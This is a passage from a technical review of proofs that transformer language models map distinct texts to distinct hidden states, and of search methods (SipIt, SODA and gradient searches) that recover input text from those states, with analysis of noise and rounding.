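This is zero exactly where the two texts collide. For ab and ba in the toy model, it is $(w-1)^2$.

The function $h$ is real-analytic, meaning that near any point it equals a convergent power series. Sums, products and exponentials are analytic, and so are quotients whose denominator is never zero. Softmax divides by a sum of exponentials, which is always positive. Normalization divides by a standard deviation that could be zero, but the tiny constant added to prevent division by zero also makes this step analytic. A transformer is a chain of such steps, and a chain of analytic functions is analytic.

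An analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, meaning a set without volume, like a curve on a sheet of paper. Its values in any small region determine its values everywhere else, so it can't be zero throughout one region and nonzero in another. ReLU, an activation function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, isn't analytic. If a token's state were ReLU of $w$ times its embedding, every negative $w$ would give all three tokens the state 0, so half of all possible weights would cause collisions.

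To show that $h$ is not zero everywhere, it is enough to find one set of weights that gives the two texts different last-token states. These weights needn't resemble a trained model, so Nikolaou and colleagues build them by hand. For "The sky is blue." with and without the full stop, the final tokens differ, so they set all the weights in the layers to zero, which makes each layer pass its input through the residual connection unchanged. Different embeddings for "blue" and the full stop then produce different last-token states. If two texts of different length end in the same token, different position vectors make the states differ.

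"The sky is blue." and "The sea is blue." have the same length and the same final token, so the difference has to reach the last position through attention. The proof switches on one attention head in the first layer and chooses its weights so that the last position attends almost entirely to the second token. The head passes on a signal if that token is "sky" and almost nothing if it is "sea", and the later layers carry the result to the last layer's output. The construction needs three perpendicular vectors whose numbers each average zero, so the theorem requires at least four numbers per vector, and GPT-2 has 768.

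Each pair of different texts therefore produces the same hidden state only for a set of weights with zero volume. There are finitely many pairs, so the union of these sets also has zero volume, and randomly initialized weights almost surely fall outside it.

### Why training doesn't create collisions

A random start isn't enough on its own to prevent collisions, because training moves the weights towards particular values. Suppose the toy model had the loss $\frac{1}{2}(w-1)^2$, which is lowest at $w = 1$, where ab and ba collide. The gradient is $w - 1$, so with a learning rate of 1, a single step takes every starting value to exactly 1 and the two inputs always collide. With a learning rate of 1/2, each step halves the distance to 1. Starting values spread over an interval stay spread over a shorter one, and no value reaches 1 in a finite number of steps unless it started there.

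The proof shows that training a transformer resembles the second case. It uses the Jacobian determinant of a gradient step, which gives the factor by which the step expands or shrinks a tiny volume of possible weights. In the toy example, the determinant is 0 with a learning rate of 1 and 1/2 with a learning rate of 1/2. For a transformer, it is another analytic function of the weights, so one example is again enough to show that it is zero only on a set without volume. Nikolaou and colleagues calculate it for a model whose weights are all zero and get

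$$(1 - \eta^2 \lVert u \rVert_2^2)^d$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $d$ is the width of the model, and $u$ is the difference between a uniform distribution over the vocabulary and the distribution that the model should predict. The length of $u$ is always below 1, so the determinant is positive for any learning rate between 0 and 1. Apart from negligible exceptions, a training step can stretch or bend a region of possible weights, but it can't flatten the region onto the collision set. The same reasoning applies to every later step.

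The restriction on the learning rate is harmless. Language models usually train at rates far below 1, and by this formula a higher rate would be a problem only if it were exactly $1/\lVert u \rVert_2$. The restriction to finitely many steps is more important. In the toy model, the states of ab and ba differ by $w - 1$. If $w$ starts at 3 and the learning rate is 1/2, this gap shrinks from 2 to less than a millionth in 21 steps. The gap never reaches zero, so the theorem holds at every step, but the two texts become steadily harder to tell apart.

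### Which models the proof covers

The published proof covers plain gradient descent with the usual cross-entropy loss, whether each step uses one example, a batch or the whole dataset. Nikolaou and colleagues don't mention Adam, momentum or weight decay, although developers train nearly all large language models with Adam or one of its variants.

In *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, von Strauss (2025) extends the theorem to the last-token state at every layer and argues that it also holds for Adam, provided that training doesn't use clipping, which caps large gradients or weights. Adam keeps running averages of past gradients, and von Strauss treats these as extra coordinates alongside the weights. His proof requires the combined starting point to be spread out over this larger space, but it isn't, because the averages always start at zero. A complete proof would have to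 show that the map from starting weights to trained weights doesn't flatten any region into a set with zero volume. There is no obvious reason why Adam would do this, but neither paper proves that it doesn't.

Nikolaou and colleagues surveyed 18 model families, including GPT-2, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. All of them use smooth activation functions such as GELU and SiLU, and the researchers conclude that the theorem covers these models. But an analytic activation function doesn't make the whole network analytic. At least seven of the 18, including Mixtral and DeepSeek-V3, are mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many feed-forward parts. A tiny change in the weights can send a token to a different part and make the output jump. The proof also excludes ReLU models such as Meta's OPT. The theorem may well be true for both kinds, since they are analytic as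 long as the same parts stay active, but proving it would take a different argument. Von Strauss names a mathematical framework that could handle ReLU but doesn't work it out.

The formal model also has a learned vector for each position, as in GPT-2. Llama and many other recent models instead encode position by rotating the vectors that attention compares to compute its scores, which makes an exact collision possible. In such a model, the texts "a", "aa" and "aaa", where each "a" is one token and nothing comes before the text, all have the same last-token state. At the first position, attention has only one vector to average. At the second, it averages two identical vectors with attention weights that sum to one, so the result is the same whatever those weights are. The feed-forward part then also receives the same vector at both positions, so the states stay equal through every layer. This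 holds for all possible settings of the model's parameters.

Llama normally avoids this collision because its tokenizer puts a start marker before every text, but Alibaba's Qwen models normally have no such marker. Von Strauss found no collisions in Qwen, but his tests compared texts of equal length, so they couldn't have detected this one. The exception affects only texts that consist of one repeated token, and the full set of hidden states still shows how many tokens there are.

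Nikolaou and colleagues give two other exceptions that someone would have to create deliberately. If two tokens have exactly the same embedding, swapping one for the other leaves the hidden states unchanged. If two positions have the same position vector, and the other weights suppress every other sign of position, texts that differ only at those two positions can give the same hidden state. Random initialization has probability zero of producing either exception. But the first can happen in practice, because developers who add tokens to a trained model sometimes initialize them all to the average of the existing embeddings. Those tokens are interchangeable until further training separates them.

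The theorem also assumes exact arithmetic, while real models round every number.

### Searching for collisions

To test real models, Nikolaou and colleagues took 100,000 texts from Wikipedia, general web pages, a mixed collection called The Pile, and Python code. They compared the last-token states of all the pairs, about 5 billion, and counted two states as a collision only if they agreed to within a very small numerical tolerance. In their plots and tables, they use a distance of $10^{-6}$ as the threshold. They found no collisions. The smallest distances were:

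| Model | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.001 | 0.129 | 0.620 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.002 | 0.187 | 1.274 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.014 | 1.336 | 9.020 |
| TinyStories-33M | 0.029 | 1.434 | 2.793 |

The published paper is inconsistent about the smallest distance for Llama's last layer, which it also gives as 1.274. Both figures are more than 600,000 times the threshold.

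Nikolaou and colleagues take the growing distances between states at greater depth as a sign that later layers separate texts more sharply. Von Strauss offers the simpler explanation that the vectors themselves get longer. He measured the distance from each state to its nearest neighbor in several Llama and Qwen models, using 100,000 web texts and film reviews. Once he divided by the average vector length, the gaps among the hardest-to-separate texts stayed roughly the same from layer to layer. They also stayed at about a fifth of the average length while he trained a small GPT-2 from scratch, which is some evidence that real training doesn't steadily push states together as the toy loss did.

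The closest pairs that Nikolaou and colleagues inspected were nearly identical pieces of Python code. One pair from Llama differed only by a few empty lines at the end. The hidden states of these texts were still clearly apart, which is reassuring because there is little reason for a model to treat such similar texts differently.

They then took the ten texts whose states were closest together, appended every token in the vocabulary to each, and compared the results. They report more than 343 billion pairs per model for GPT-2 Small and Google's Gemma3-1B. That total fits Gemma, whose vocabulary allows about 34 billion pairs of continuations per text, but GPT-2's smaller vocabulary allows only about 1.3 billion. The total also suggests that they compared only continuations of the same text. If so, the pairs in this exhaustive test differed only in the final token, which is the easiest kind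 of difference to preserve because the residual connection adds that token's embedding directly to the state.

Another of their experiments is more relevant to what attention passes on. They took 10,000 passages of 50 tokens from Wikipedia and ended each with "Complete this: The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy". The next word is always "dog", and the last dozen or so tokens are identical, so attention must have carried any difference between the final tokens' states from the earlier text. The smallest distance between two of these states in Llama-3.1-8B was 0.046 after the first layer and 6.227 after the last. However, the passages differed in nearly all their tokens, and changing a single early word would have been a harder test.

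*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) extends the theorem from last-token states to next-token probabilities, under the same assumptions. Two different texts can both make "dog" the most likely next word, but the model will almost surely assign at least one token a different probability after each text.

Hidden states don't seem to get closer together as texts get longer in these samples. In GPT-2 Small, the smallest distance rose quickly over the first few dozen tokens and then leveled off, with no sign of decline up to about 500 tokens. Gemma3-1B behaved similarly. Von Strauss reports that separation per changed token shrinks with length, but this doesn't show that the states get closer, because he divides the distance between two states by the number of positions at which the texts differ. Most of his pairs are unrelated texts, which differ at almost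 every position, so the divisor grows with length. Even if the distances stayed the same, his measure would fall by a factor of about 32 between 16 and 512 tokens.

### Token sequences and continuous embeddings

The theorem is about sequences of tokens, but a gradient search moves through continuous embeddings, where collisions in the last token's state are unavoidable. If both numbers in the toy model can take any value, adding $w$ to the first and subtracting 1 from the second leaves the state unchanged, so every $w$ causes collisions, including the harmless $w = 3$. Collisions also occur in a real model's last-token state for any text of two or more tokens, because the state has fewer numbers than the input, and no continuous function can map a space into one with fewer dimensions without sending some points to the same place. The full set of hidden states has enough dimensions to avoid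 this problem, but many-to-one steps and poor conditioning can still cause collisions or near-collisions there.

The proof fails for continuous embeddings when it moves from one pair of inputs to all pairs. In the toy model, the inputs (0, 1) and ($v$, 0) have the states $w$ and $v$, so they collide only if $w$ equals $v$. Each choice of $v$ gives one bad value of $w$, but $v$ can be any number, so the bad values cover every possible $w$. Tokens form only finitely many pairs, so their bad values can't cover every $w$.

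Badger's results on trained GPT-2 are therefore compatible with the theorem. His search could end at embeddings whose states nearly matched the target, even though no other text has the target's states. Converting those embeddings to tokens changes them, and the resulting gibberish has different states. In his 2026 work on memory models, Badger accepts that an input generated to match a model's output is generally not guaranteed to resemble the original. Nikolaou and colleagues recommend thinking of a language model as a function of token sequences instead of embeddings.

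### How close can two states be?

A stronger objection to the theorem's practical importance is that two hidden states can differ by too little for the difference to be useful. The theorem guarantees that the states differ but sets no minimum distance between them, and for long texts some of these distances must be extremely small.

Suppose that $N$ last-token states, each with $d$ numbers, all lie within a distance $R$ of the origin and at least $\delta$ apart. Balls of radius $\delta/2$ around the states then don't overlap, and all of them fit inside a ball of radius $R + \delta/2$. Comparing the volumes gives

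$$\delta \leq \frac{2R}{N^{1/d} - 1}$$

GPT-2 has $50{,}257^{1024}$ possible inputs of maximum length and 768 numbers per state, so at least two of those inputs must have states within about a millionth of $R$ of each other. Nearly every input of that length has a neighbor within twice that distance. If a large share of them didn't, the same volume argument, applied to those inputs alone, would show that at least two of them were that close, which is a contradiction.

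The limit is much tighter for models that accept longer texts. Llama-3.1-8B takes up to 131,072 tokens, or 32 for each of the 4,096 numbers in its last-token state, so the smallest gap between two states must be below $10^{-163}R$. Nearly all of those inputs are gibberish, but even if only ten tokens were plausible at each position, some two plausible texts would still have states within about $2 \times 10^{-32}R$ of each other, far below ordinary rounding error. A search that compared 100,000 texts had practically no chance of finding such a pair.

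This crowding doesn't affect short texts or the full set of hidden states, which grows with the text. Someone who has all the states and knows the first part of a text only needs to tell apart the possible next tokens. Nikolaou and colleagues measured how far apart the states for different next tokens are in GPT-2 Small. They took 100 texts and tried each of the same 1,000 tokens as the next token. The distance between the two closest states averaged 1.85 after the first layer and 4.64 after the last.

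## Can a better search recover the exact input?

A search that has the full set of hidden states can recover the text one token at a time, fixing each token before it looks for the next. Nikolaou and colleagues published an algorithm that does this, SipIt ("Sequential Inverse Prompt via Iterative Updates"), together with their injectivity proof. It recovered every text in their tests.

### One token at a time

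In the toy model where ab and ba share the last-token state 3, the full set of states for ab is (1, 3). SipIt would first try a, b and c at the first position, which give the states 1, 2 and 3, so only a matches. It would then keep a and try aa, ab and ac, whose second states are 2, 3 and 4, and accept ab. SipIt can distinguish ab from ba despite their shared last state because the first state of ba is 2.

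In a real model, let $F(v)$ be the state that the model produces at the current position when token $v$ follows the tokens already recovered, and let $\hat h$ be the recorded state. SipIt accepts $v$ if

$$\lVert F(v) - \hat h \rVert_2 \leq \varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small tolerance. Different tokens almost surely give different states after the same earlier tokens, so if the tolerance is small enough, only the right token passes.

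Trying every token at each position in turn takes at most $T \times |V|$ tests for a text of $T$ tokens and a vocabulary of $|V|$. For 20 tokens and GPT-2's vocabulary, that is about a million tests, while there are about $10^{94}$ possible texts. This bound holds whatever order the candidates are tried in, and gradient descent only helps put the right token early in that order.

To choose the order in which it tests tokens, SipIt places an adjustable vector at the current position, after the embeddings of the known tokens. It runs the model and moves the vector one gradient step to reduce the squared distance between the resulting state and the recorded one. It then tests the token whose embedding is nearest to the vector with a forward pass. If the token fails, SipIt rules it out, takes another gradient step and tests the nearest remaining token. After every 50 candidates, it moves the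 vector onto the nearest untried token's embedding to keep the search from drifting far from real tokens.

A bad gradient in SipIt only means more candidates to test, whereas in Badger's joint search it can make a vector settle in the wrong place and become a wrong token.

### How fast and how accurate is SipIt?

Nikolaou and colleagues tested SipIt on the smallest GPT-2 with 100 texts of 20 tokens each, 90 of them meaningful sentences and 10 random tokens. They compared it with a brute-force version that tries candidates in random order, and with an adapted version of HardPrompts, the method from *Hard Prompts Made Easy* (Wen, Jain and colleagues, 2023).

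| Method | Mean time per text (seconds) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SipIt | 28 | 100% |
| Brute force | 3,890 | 100% |
| Adapted HardPrompts | 6,133 | 0% |

The times for SipIt vary a lot between texts, with a standard deviation of 36 seconds.

The brute-force result matters most for the question of what the states contain, because it shows that the known earlier tokens and the forward-pass check are enough to recover these texts exactly, without a gradient. The gradient made the search about 140 times faster, but this advantage may depend on the implementation. In random order, the right token comes up after about 25,000 candidates on average, so brute force spent roughly 8 milliseconds on each, which suggests it ran them one by one. GPT-2's blocks have about 85 million parameters, and by a rough count, the A100 chip used in these tests could run the whole vocabulary through them in about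 a second if it processed thousands of candidates together. At that speed, brute force would take about as long as SipIt. But testing every token at one position takes about 200 times as much computing for Llama-3.1-8B, which has more parameters and a larger vocabulary.

HardPrompts is a weak baseline. Wen and colleagues designed it to find prompts for models that combine images and text, where any prompt with the desired effect will do. Nikolaou and colleagues replaced its objective with the distance between hidden states and gave it about 250,000 steps per text, but took the step sizes and stopping rules from SipIt. HardPrompts adjusts all the tokens together, but nobody tuned it for this task, so its failure is weak evidence against joint search.

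They also ran SipIt on 150 texts of 100 tokens. It again recovered every token:

| Source of the texts | Mean time per text (seconds) |
|---|---|
| WebText, GPT-2's training data | 146 |
| Wikipedia | 129 |
| Random tokens | 107 |

The time per token was 1.1 to 1.5 seconds, compared with 1.4 seconds for the shorter texts, so it didn't grow noticeably with length. Random tokens were the fastest to recover. Nikolaou and colleagues suggest that the states of natural sentences lie in tighter clusters, where the loss is flatter and the gradient is less informative.

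The search time rises only mildly with the depth of the layer, even though a pass through all twelve blocks takes far more computation than a pass through one. Either the search needs to test fewer candidates at deeper layers, or steps that take the same time at every layer, such as sorting the vocabulary, make up much of the total.

SipIt also worked on larger models. It recovered a set of sentences exactly from Mistral-7B in 73 seconds on average and from Llama-3.1-8B in 345 seconds. For each token, it tested about 0.2 percent of each model's vocabulary, or roughly 70 candidates for Mistral and 280 for Llama, whose vocabulary is four times as large.

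All these results depend on having the state at every position, so they aren't evidence that attention passes much information between positions. Nikolaou and colleagues leave to future work the problem of recovering a text from the last-token state alone.

### Searching first and checking afterwards

Słowikowski and Majewski also recover one token at a time, but they check the nearest tokens only after the gradient search has ended.

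They tested three settings on the last layer of the smallest GPT-2, always with texts of ten tokens:

| Maximum steps | Candidates | Texts | Exact matches (%) | Seconds per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 100 | 100 from Wikipedia | 10.0 | 11.1 |
| 600 | 100 | 100 from the web | 35.0 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 450 from the web | 66.9 | 15.4 |
| 2,000 | 10,000 | 200 from the web | 97.5 | 27.5 |

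Słowikowski and Majewski attribute the rise from 66.9 to 97.5 percent to the longer list of candidates. But they also doubled the number of steps, and in a separate test with 2,000 steps and 2,000 candidates they got about 84 percent. If the samples are comparable, the extra steps account for about 17 of the 31 percentage points, slightly more than the roughly 14 from the extra candidates.

For comparison, they ran the released SipIt code on 100 texts of the same kind. It recovered all of them at 0.65 seconds per token. Their own search recovered 73 percent with the middle setting and 96 percent with the most thorough one, at 17.8 and 30.6 seconds per token. SipIt is faster because it tests a token after every gradient step and stops as soon as one matches, whereas their search may spend hundreds of steps refining a vector that is already closest to the right token. SipIt is more accurate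 because it can go through the whole vocabulary if necessary, while even their longest list covers only a fifth of it.

### How a search can tell that it has failed

In Słowikowski and Majewski's search, the error that reveals a failed reconstruction also shows where the first wrong token is. The error jumps at that token and stays high at later positions, because the model computes the later states from a text that contains the wrong token, so even the right next token no longer reproduces the recorded state.

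The search could stop at the jump and test the remaining tokens before moving on. Słowikowski and Majewski use the jump only to detect failures, so one early mistake can ruin the rest of a text that the search might otherwise have recovered.

SipIt seems to keep this signal, although they argue that checking tokens during the search loses it. Anyone can run a finished reconstruction through the model and compare its states with the recorded ones, whichever search produced it. SipIt makes the same comparison for each token before accepting it, and would detect a failure when no token in the vocabulary passed.

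### Are common words harder to recover?

Słowikowski and Majewski's search failed most often on the most common tokens in English, such as "the", "and", "of" and the comma. Of 542 errors in the 450 web texts, 417 were on tokens that begin with a space, which usually marks the start of a word in GPT-2's vocabulary. They explain that the embeddings of common function words lie close together, so a vector that is slightly off can easily end up nearer to the wrong one, while names, digits and technical terms have more space around them. They conclude that sensitive details may be easier to recover than ordinary words.

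The counts are weaker evidence for this than they seem. "The" would top a list of errors even if every token were equally hard, because it occurs so often. Most tokens in English text also begin with a space, so their 77 percent share of the errors may be close to their share of the text. Comparing the difficulty of tokens requires the error rate for each kind.

The count also mixes two causes of error. The search recovered 66.9 percent of the texts exactly and failed on about 149, and each failed text has only one first mistake. So at least 390 of the 542 errors came after an earlier one, when the search was already working with the wrong beginning. Counting only first mistakes would test the explanation better.

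SipIt recovered random texts faster than natural ones, which gives the idea some independent support because random tokens are usually rare.

Later positions were also harder. The search converged fastest on the first token, and the median loss after a given number of steps rose with each position. Słowikowski and Majewski suggest that a longer preceding text constrains the search more tightly and that small mismatches from earlier positions add up. Neither explanation is convincing when the earlier tokens have been recovered correctly, because the search always has 768 numbers to find and 768 to match, and a correct token leaves no mismatch beyond rounding error.

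Mistakes in earlier tokens probably explain part of the rise. By the tenth token, up to a third of the texts contained a mistake, which makes a good match much harder or impossible and raises the median. SipIt never continues from a token that fails its test, and its time per token was about the same for 20 tokens as for 100. Even without these mistakes, the first position may differ from the rest, because its state is the only one that doesn't depend on other tokens.

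### Larger models and longer texts

*Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy* contains the most ambitious tests of joint search. Its gradient methods adjust the vectors at all positions together, usually for 50,000 steps. For each position, they then pick the token whose embedding is closest in direction to the optimized vector, without using a forward pass to check it.

The longest text was a medical question of 4,112 tokens. From the middle layer of Llama-3-8B, the search reached an F1 score of 86.9 percent, so roughly one token in eight was wrong or missing. With better settings, it averaged an F1 of 97 percent on the 25 longest prompts from the same medical collection. The search recovered none of these long prompts exactly.

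Many of the mistakes look easy to fix. In one prompt, the search returned "boyfriend" for "friend", which was the third-nearest token. If the earlier tokens were right, a left-to-right check would have had to test only three candidates there. The study proposes beam search, which keeps several possible texts as it goes, but this is unnecessary when the hidden state at every position is available, because each token can be settled before moving to the next.

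The errors were stranger at deeper layers. At layer 8 of Llama-2-7B, the plain embedding search turned "2/2/2017" into "två017" ("två" is Swedish for "two"). At the middle layer, the reconstructions contained many stray Russian and Korean tokens. The study attributes its failures at depth to exploding gradients, so SipIt's approach should help there because it can still reach the right token when the gradient points the wrong way.

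Gradient search also needs the weights of the model that produced the hidden states. With Llama-3-8B's own weights, one setting gave an F1 of 90.6 percent on long mental-health questions. When the states came from a version fine-tuned on medical text but the search used the original weights, F1 fell to 32.1 percent. Training the original model to imitate the fine-tuned model's states raised F1 to 43.4 percent.

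The researchers also trained T5, a language model, on pairs of texts and middle-layer states to turn the states into text. This method doesn't need the weights of the model that produced the states. On short instructions similar to its training data, T5 recovered 61 percent of the texts exactly from Llama-3.1-8B, with an F1 of 96.9 percent. The gradient search recovered only 32 percent of similar instructions from the middle layer of Llama-2-7B.

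But T5 did much worse on unfamiliar text. The same trained model exactly recovered only 13 percent of a different set of instructions, though those were also longer. Another trained version, given states from the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3.3, reached an F1 of 91 percent on mental-health questions and 60 percent on coding prompts. Gradient search inserted meaningless tokens, while T5 wrote fluent text but sometimes left out whole sentences. T5's score, like those of the decoders that read a last-token state, depends partly on how well it can predict text from what it has learned about language.

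### Working back from the model's output

SipIt can't start from the last-token state alone, but in *GPT, But Backwards*, Skapars, Manino and colleagues (2025) tried a search that starts from nearly the same information, the scores the model gives to every possible next token. If the model's output matrix has full rank, these scores determine the final last-token state after normalization.

The SODA algorithm searches jointly over weighted mixtures of the vocabulary, as Song and Raghunathan's does. After each step, it takes the token with the largest weight at every position and runs the resulting text through the model. If the scores match, it stops.

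SODA exactly recovered 79.5 percent of random texts of one to ten tokens from TinyStories-33M, a small model trained on children's stories. It never found a different text with matching scores, which fits the injectivity proof. The method assumes that the length of the text is known, but searches with the wrong length also found no false matches, so one can try several lengths.

SODA recovered 93.7 percent of random five-token texts from the smallest GPT-2, even though the earlier count of equations and unknowns gave reason to expect searches from the last-token state to fail. Restricting the search to mixtures probably helps, because it rules out many of the vectors that a free search could end up with. The check probably helps too, because it lets SODA stop when the largest weights pick out the right text, even if the mixture isn't a perfect match.

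SODA has trouble with longer texts. It recovered every two-token text in fewer than 1,000 steps, but the number of steps needed seems to grow exponentially with length. In a test on texts of 15 to 25 tokens containing personal information, it recovered none exactly and put only 2.6 percent of the tokens in the right place.

The main practical advantage of having all the hidden states, rather than only the last, is that a search can confirm tokens one at a time. SipIt confirms the first token before it looks for the second, so its worst-case search time grows in proportion to the input's length. The last token's state depends on every token, so a search that has only this state can't confirm a correct guess at the first token while the others are wrong. SODA had the most trouble with tokens in the middle of the text. Skapars and colleagues think the output retains the last token most clearly,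 but they don't know why the first was also easier to recover.

Natural text was easier to recover with SODA than random text, the opposite of SipIt's result. SODA recovered 95.7 percent of texts from the children's stories and 87.6 percent of Reddit comments. Skapars and colleagues suggest that the scores retain more information about the kind of text the model was trained on. A penalty that favored fluent text raised the recovery rate on the stories to 98.1 percent but lowered it on random texts to 75.3 percent.

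Inputs weren't consistently harder to recover from larger models. GPT-2 XL, with 1.5 billion parameters, gave almost the same result on five-token texts as the smallest GPT-2. For Qwen-2.5-3B, exact recovery fell to 42.4 percent. Skapars and colleagues suspect the cause is its vocabulary, which is three times as large as GPT-2's. But the models also differ in other ways, and the search ran for the same number of steps on each.

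Their most useful experiment for judging other searches changes the optimizer but keeps the same model and texts. SODA uses Adam with three changes. It shrinks the adjustable numbers slightly at every step (weight decay), regularly clears Adam's running averages and sometimes restarts from random values, and omits Adam's usual correction for those averages starting at zero.

| Version of the search | Exact matches (%) |
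|---|---|
| Complete SODA | 79.5 |
| With Adam's usual correction | 45.5 |
| Without resets | 44.2 |
| Without weight decay | 20.0 |
| Mixtures with none of the three changes | 23.4 |
| Search over free embeddings, with none of the three changes | 24.6 |

The scores in every row contained the same information about the texts, but exact recovery ranged from 20 to almost 80 percent. A researcher who tried only the plain embedding search might have concluded that three quarters of the texts were lost. The last two rows also show that using mixtures made no difference by itself. Mixtures helped only when combined with the changes to the optimizer.

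### What made the difference on GPT-2?

Researchers have now tried several searches on the smallest trained GPT-2:

| Search | Information used | Texts | Exact recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Badger's joint search | All states after the first block | One sentence of 5 tokens | None |
| Adapted HardPrompts, joint | All states at one layer | 100 texts of 20 tokens | 0% |
| SODA, joint | Scores for the next token | Random texts of 5 tokens | 93.7% |
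| Słowikowski and Majewski's search, token by token | All states at the last layer | 200 texts of 10 tokens | 97.5% |
| SipIt, token by token | All states at one layer | 100 texts of 20 tokens | 100% |

A joint search can work on trained GPT-2, at least for five tokens. SODA is a joint search, and it recovered nearly all the texts that were as short as "The sky is blue." It had less information than Badger's search, because it works from the final scores, which the model computes from the first block's states. Searching token by token may therefore not be what made the difference.

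The successful token-by-token searches differ from Badger's in at least four ways: they work from known earlier tokens at each step, use other optimizers and starting points, convert vectors to tokens by finding the nearest embedding instead of using the pseudo-inverse, and check the result with a forward pass. No experiment has changed these one at a time in Badger's search, so how much each contributed is unknown.

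Brute force recovers everything without an optimizer or any vectors to convert, so knowing the earlier tokens and checking candidates are together sufficient. SODA's results show that the optimizer can matter a great deal in a joint search, though Skapars and colleagues tested this on TinyStories-33M and started from the scores. Słowikowski and Majewski's results suggest that checking more candidates helps even with the same number of steps. The conversion from vectors to tokens is the least studied part. Badger's success with a five-word vocabulary suggests that it was part of the problem, but nobody has compared the pseudo-inverse with the nearest embedding on the same set of vectors.

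A simple experiment would repeat Badger's search on one trained block, keep the final vectors, and rank all 50,257 tokens at each position by their distance from the vector there. Checking the tokens from left to right would recover the sentence even if the search had gone badly, so the rank of each correct token would be the useful measurement. If the correct tokens ranked near the top, the search had mostly worked and the errors came from converting its vectors to tokens, whereas ranks scattered through the list would mean the search never came near the correct vectors.

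## How much noise, rounding and truncation can the information withstand?

SipIt recovered every text from accurate copies of the hidden states. In practice the copies may be less accurate, because many systems store numbers at low precision to save memory, and someone may add noise to protect privacy. The injectivity proof covers neither case, because it doesn't guarantee a minimum distance between states, and rounding or noise can erase a tiny difference.

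### When do collisions become unavoidable?

A state of $d$ numbers with $b$ bits each can take at most $2^{db}$ values, while a vocabulary of $|V|$ tokens allows $|V|^T$ texts of length $T$. Once the texts outnumber the values, at least two texts must share a state, just as two of any 13 people must share a birth month. This happens when

$$T \log_2 |V| > d\,b$$

GPT-2's longest input takes about 15,990 bits, which fit in the last-token state at 32-bit precision but not at 16-bit:

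| Model | Bits per number | Bits in the last-token state | Collisions certain from | Longest input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 32 | 24,576 | no permitted length | 1,024 tokens |
| GPT-2 | 16 | 12,288 | 787 tokens | 1,024 tokens |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16 | 65,536 | 3,863 tokens | 131,072 tokens |

Collisions probably begin at much shorter lengths. If rounding scattered the texts over the possible states at random, two of them would probably share a state at about half these lengths, around 390 tokens for GPT-2 and 1,930 for Llama. This is the birthday problem, in which 23 people are enough to make a shared birthday likely. Such collisions aren't a concern for the full set of hidden states, because each 17-bit token adds another 65,536 bits in Llama.

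Nearly all the texts in this count are gibberish, and ordinary text needs far fewer bits. If a language model gives the next token a probability of 1/2, anyone with the same model can record that token in one bit. A token with a probability of 1/1,000 takes about ten bits. *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* found that one input vector of Llama-3.1-8B could hold about twice as many tokens of book text as of random words, 1,568 against 792. In bits, the two amounts were nearly the same, about 4,900 and 4,500.

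Book text therefore took roughly three bits per token. At that rate, 65,536 bits would be enough for about 21,000 tokens. GPT-2's 16-bit state has 12 bits per token even at full context length, which is enough to give every ordinary English text a distinct state, though this doesn't show that the model uses that capacity well.

The figure of 1,568 tokens also needs correcting, because the original test supplied the correct earlier tokens at every step. In *Progressive Cramming*, Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026) had the model generate text from such vectors without that help, and its accuracy fell from 99.96 to 40 percent. They then built up each text one token at a time, adding the next token only when the vector reproduced everything so far. These vectors regenerated an average of 1,438 tokens exactly. As the text grew, the region of vectors that could reproduce it with near-perfect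 accuracy shrank, so a vector that holds more text probably tolerates less noise.

### Half the gap

In the toy model, the states for a, b and c at the first position are 1, 2 and 3. If noise changes b's state from 2 to 2.4, the nearest state is still 2, but at 2.6 the nearest is 3. Nikolaou and colleagues proved more generally that SipIt still recovers the text if the noise at each position is smaller than half the distance between the two closest candidate states.

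This is a worst-case guarantee, and random noise usually does less harm than its length suggests. To confuse two states, it has to push one towards the other, and most of its length points elsewhere. Bell (2026), in *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle*, gives the probability that a noisy state ends up closer to one particular wrong candidate:

$$P = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{g}{2\sigma}\right)$$

Here $g$ is the gap between the two states, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise along the line between them, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. When $\sigma$ is a tenth of the gap, the mistake happens about once in 3.5 million tries. At a quarter of the gap it happens 2.3 percent of the time, and at half the gap 16 percent. With tens of thousands of candidates, recovery can go from nearly perfect to poor over a small range of noise levels.

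### Rounded states and rounded weights

Rounding is easier to deal with than noise because it is deterministic. A search can round each candidate's state in the same way as the recorded one and compare the results, so it can accept a wrong input only if that input's state rounds to the same values as the true input's.

von Strauss looked for such collisions in Llama and Qwen models. After rounding the last-token states to 8 bits per number he found none, but at 4 bits he found a small number, mostly in deeper layers. Lack of room can't explain them. Even at 4 bits, a state with 4,096 numbers has 16,384 bits, and labeling 100,000 texts takes only 17. A few very large coordinates may be responsible. If the largest number in a state is 100 and the 4-bit scale has to reach it, the steps are about 14 wide and everything below 7 becomes zero.

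In GPT-2's sixth layer, Bell measured the gap between the state for the right next token and the nearest alternative. With 128 of the 768 directions removed, the median gap was 43.5 at 16 bits and 47.6 at 4 bits. Typical gaps therefore survive coarse rounding, though a few collisions like those that von Strauss found would barely change the median.

Nikolaou and colleagues rounded the models' weights instead of their states. They found no collisions with 4-bit or 8-bit weights, and the smallest distance between states grew in all three models that they compared with full-precision versions. SipIt also recovered 50 texts of ten tokens exactly from Mistral-7B and from Llama-3.1-8B with 4-bit weights. The paper presents this as robustness to noise, but the search apparently used the same rounded model that produced the states, in which case it had no noise to overcome.

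None of these three studies tried to recover text from rounded states. Token-by-token checking should work well at 8 bits, given the gaps, and probably for most short texts at 4 bits.

A mismatch in precision is more of a problem, because the search can't reproduce the recorded states exactly. Two 16-bit formats are common: BF16, with a relative rounding error of up to about 0.4 percent per operation, and FP16, with up to about 0.05 percent. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) compared TinyLlama-1.1B in both formats. The distance between the two versions of a hidden state grew from 0.002 at the start of the network to 0.92 at the last layer. By the half-gap rule, a search at the last layer in the wrong format would be sure to find the right token only where the candidates' states were more than 1.84 apart.

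### Noise on every position

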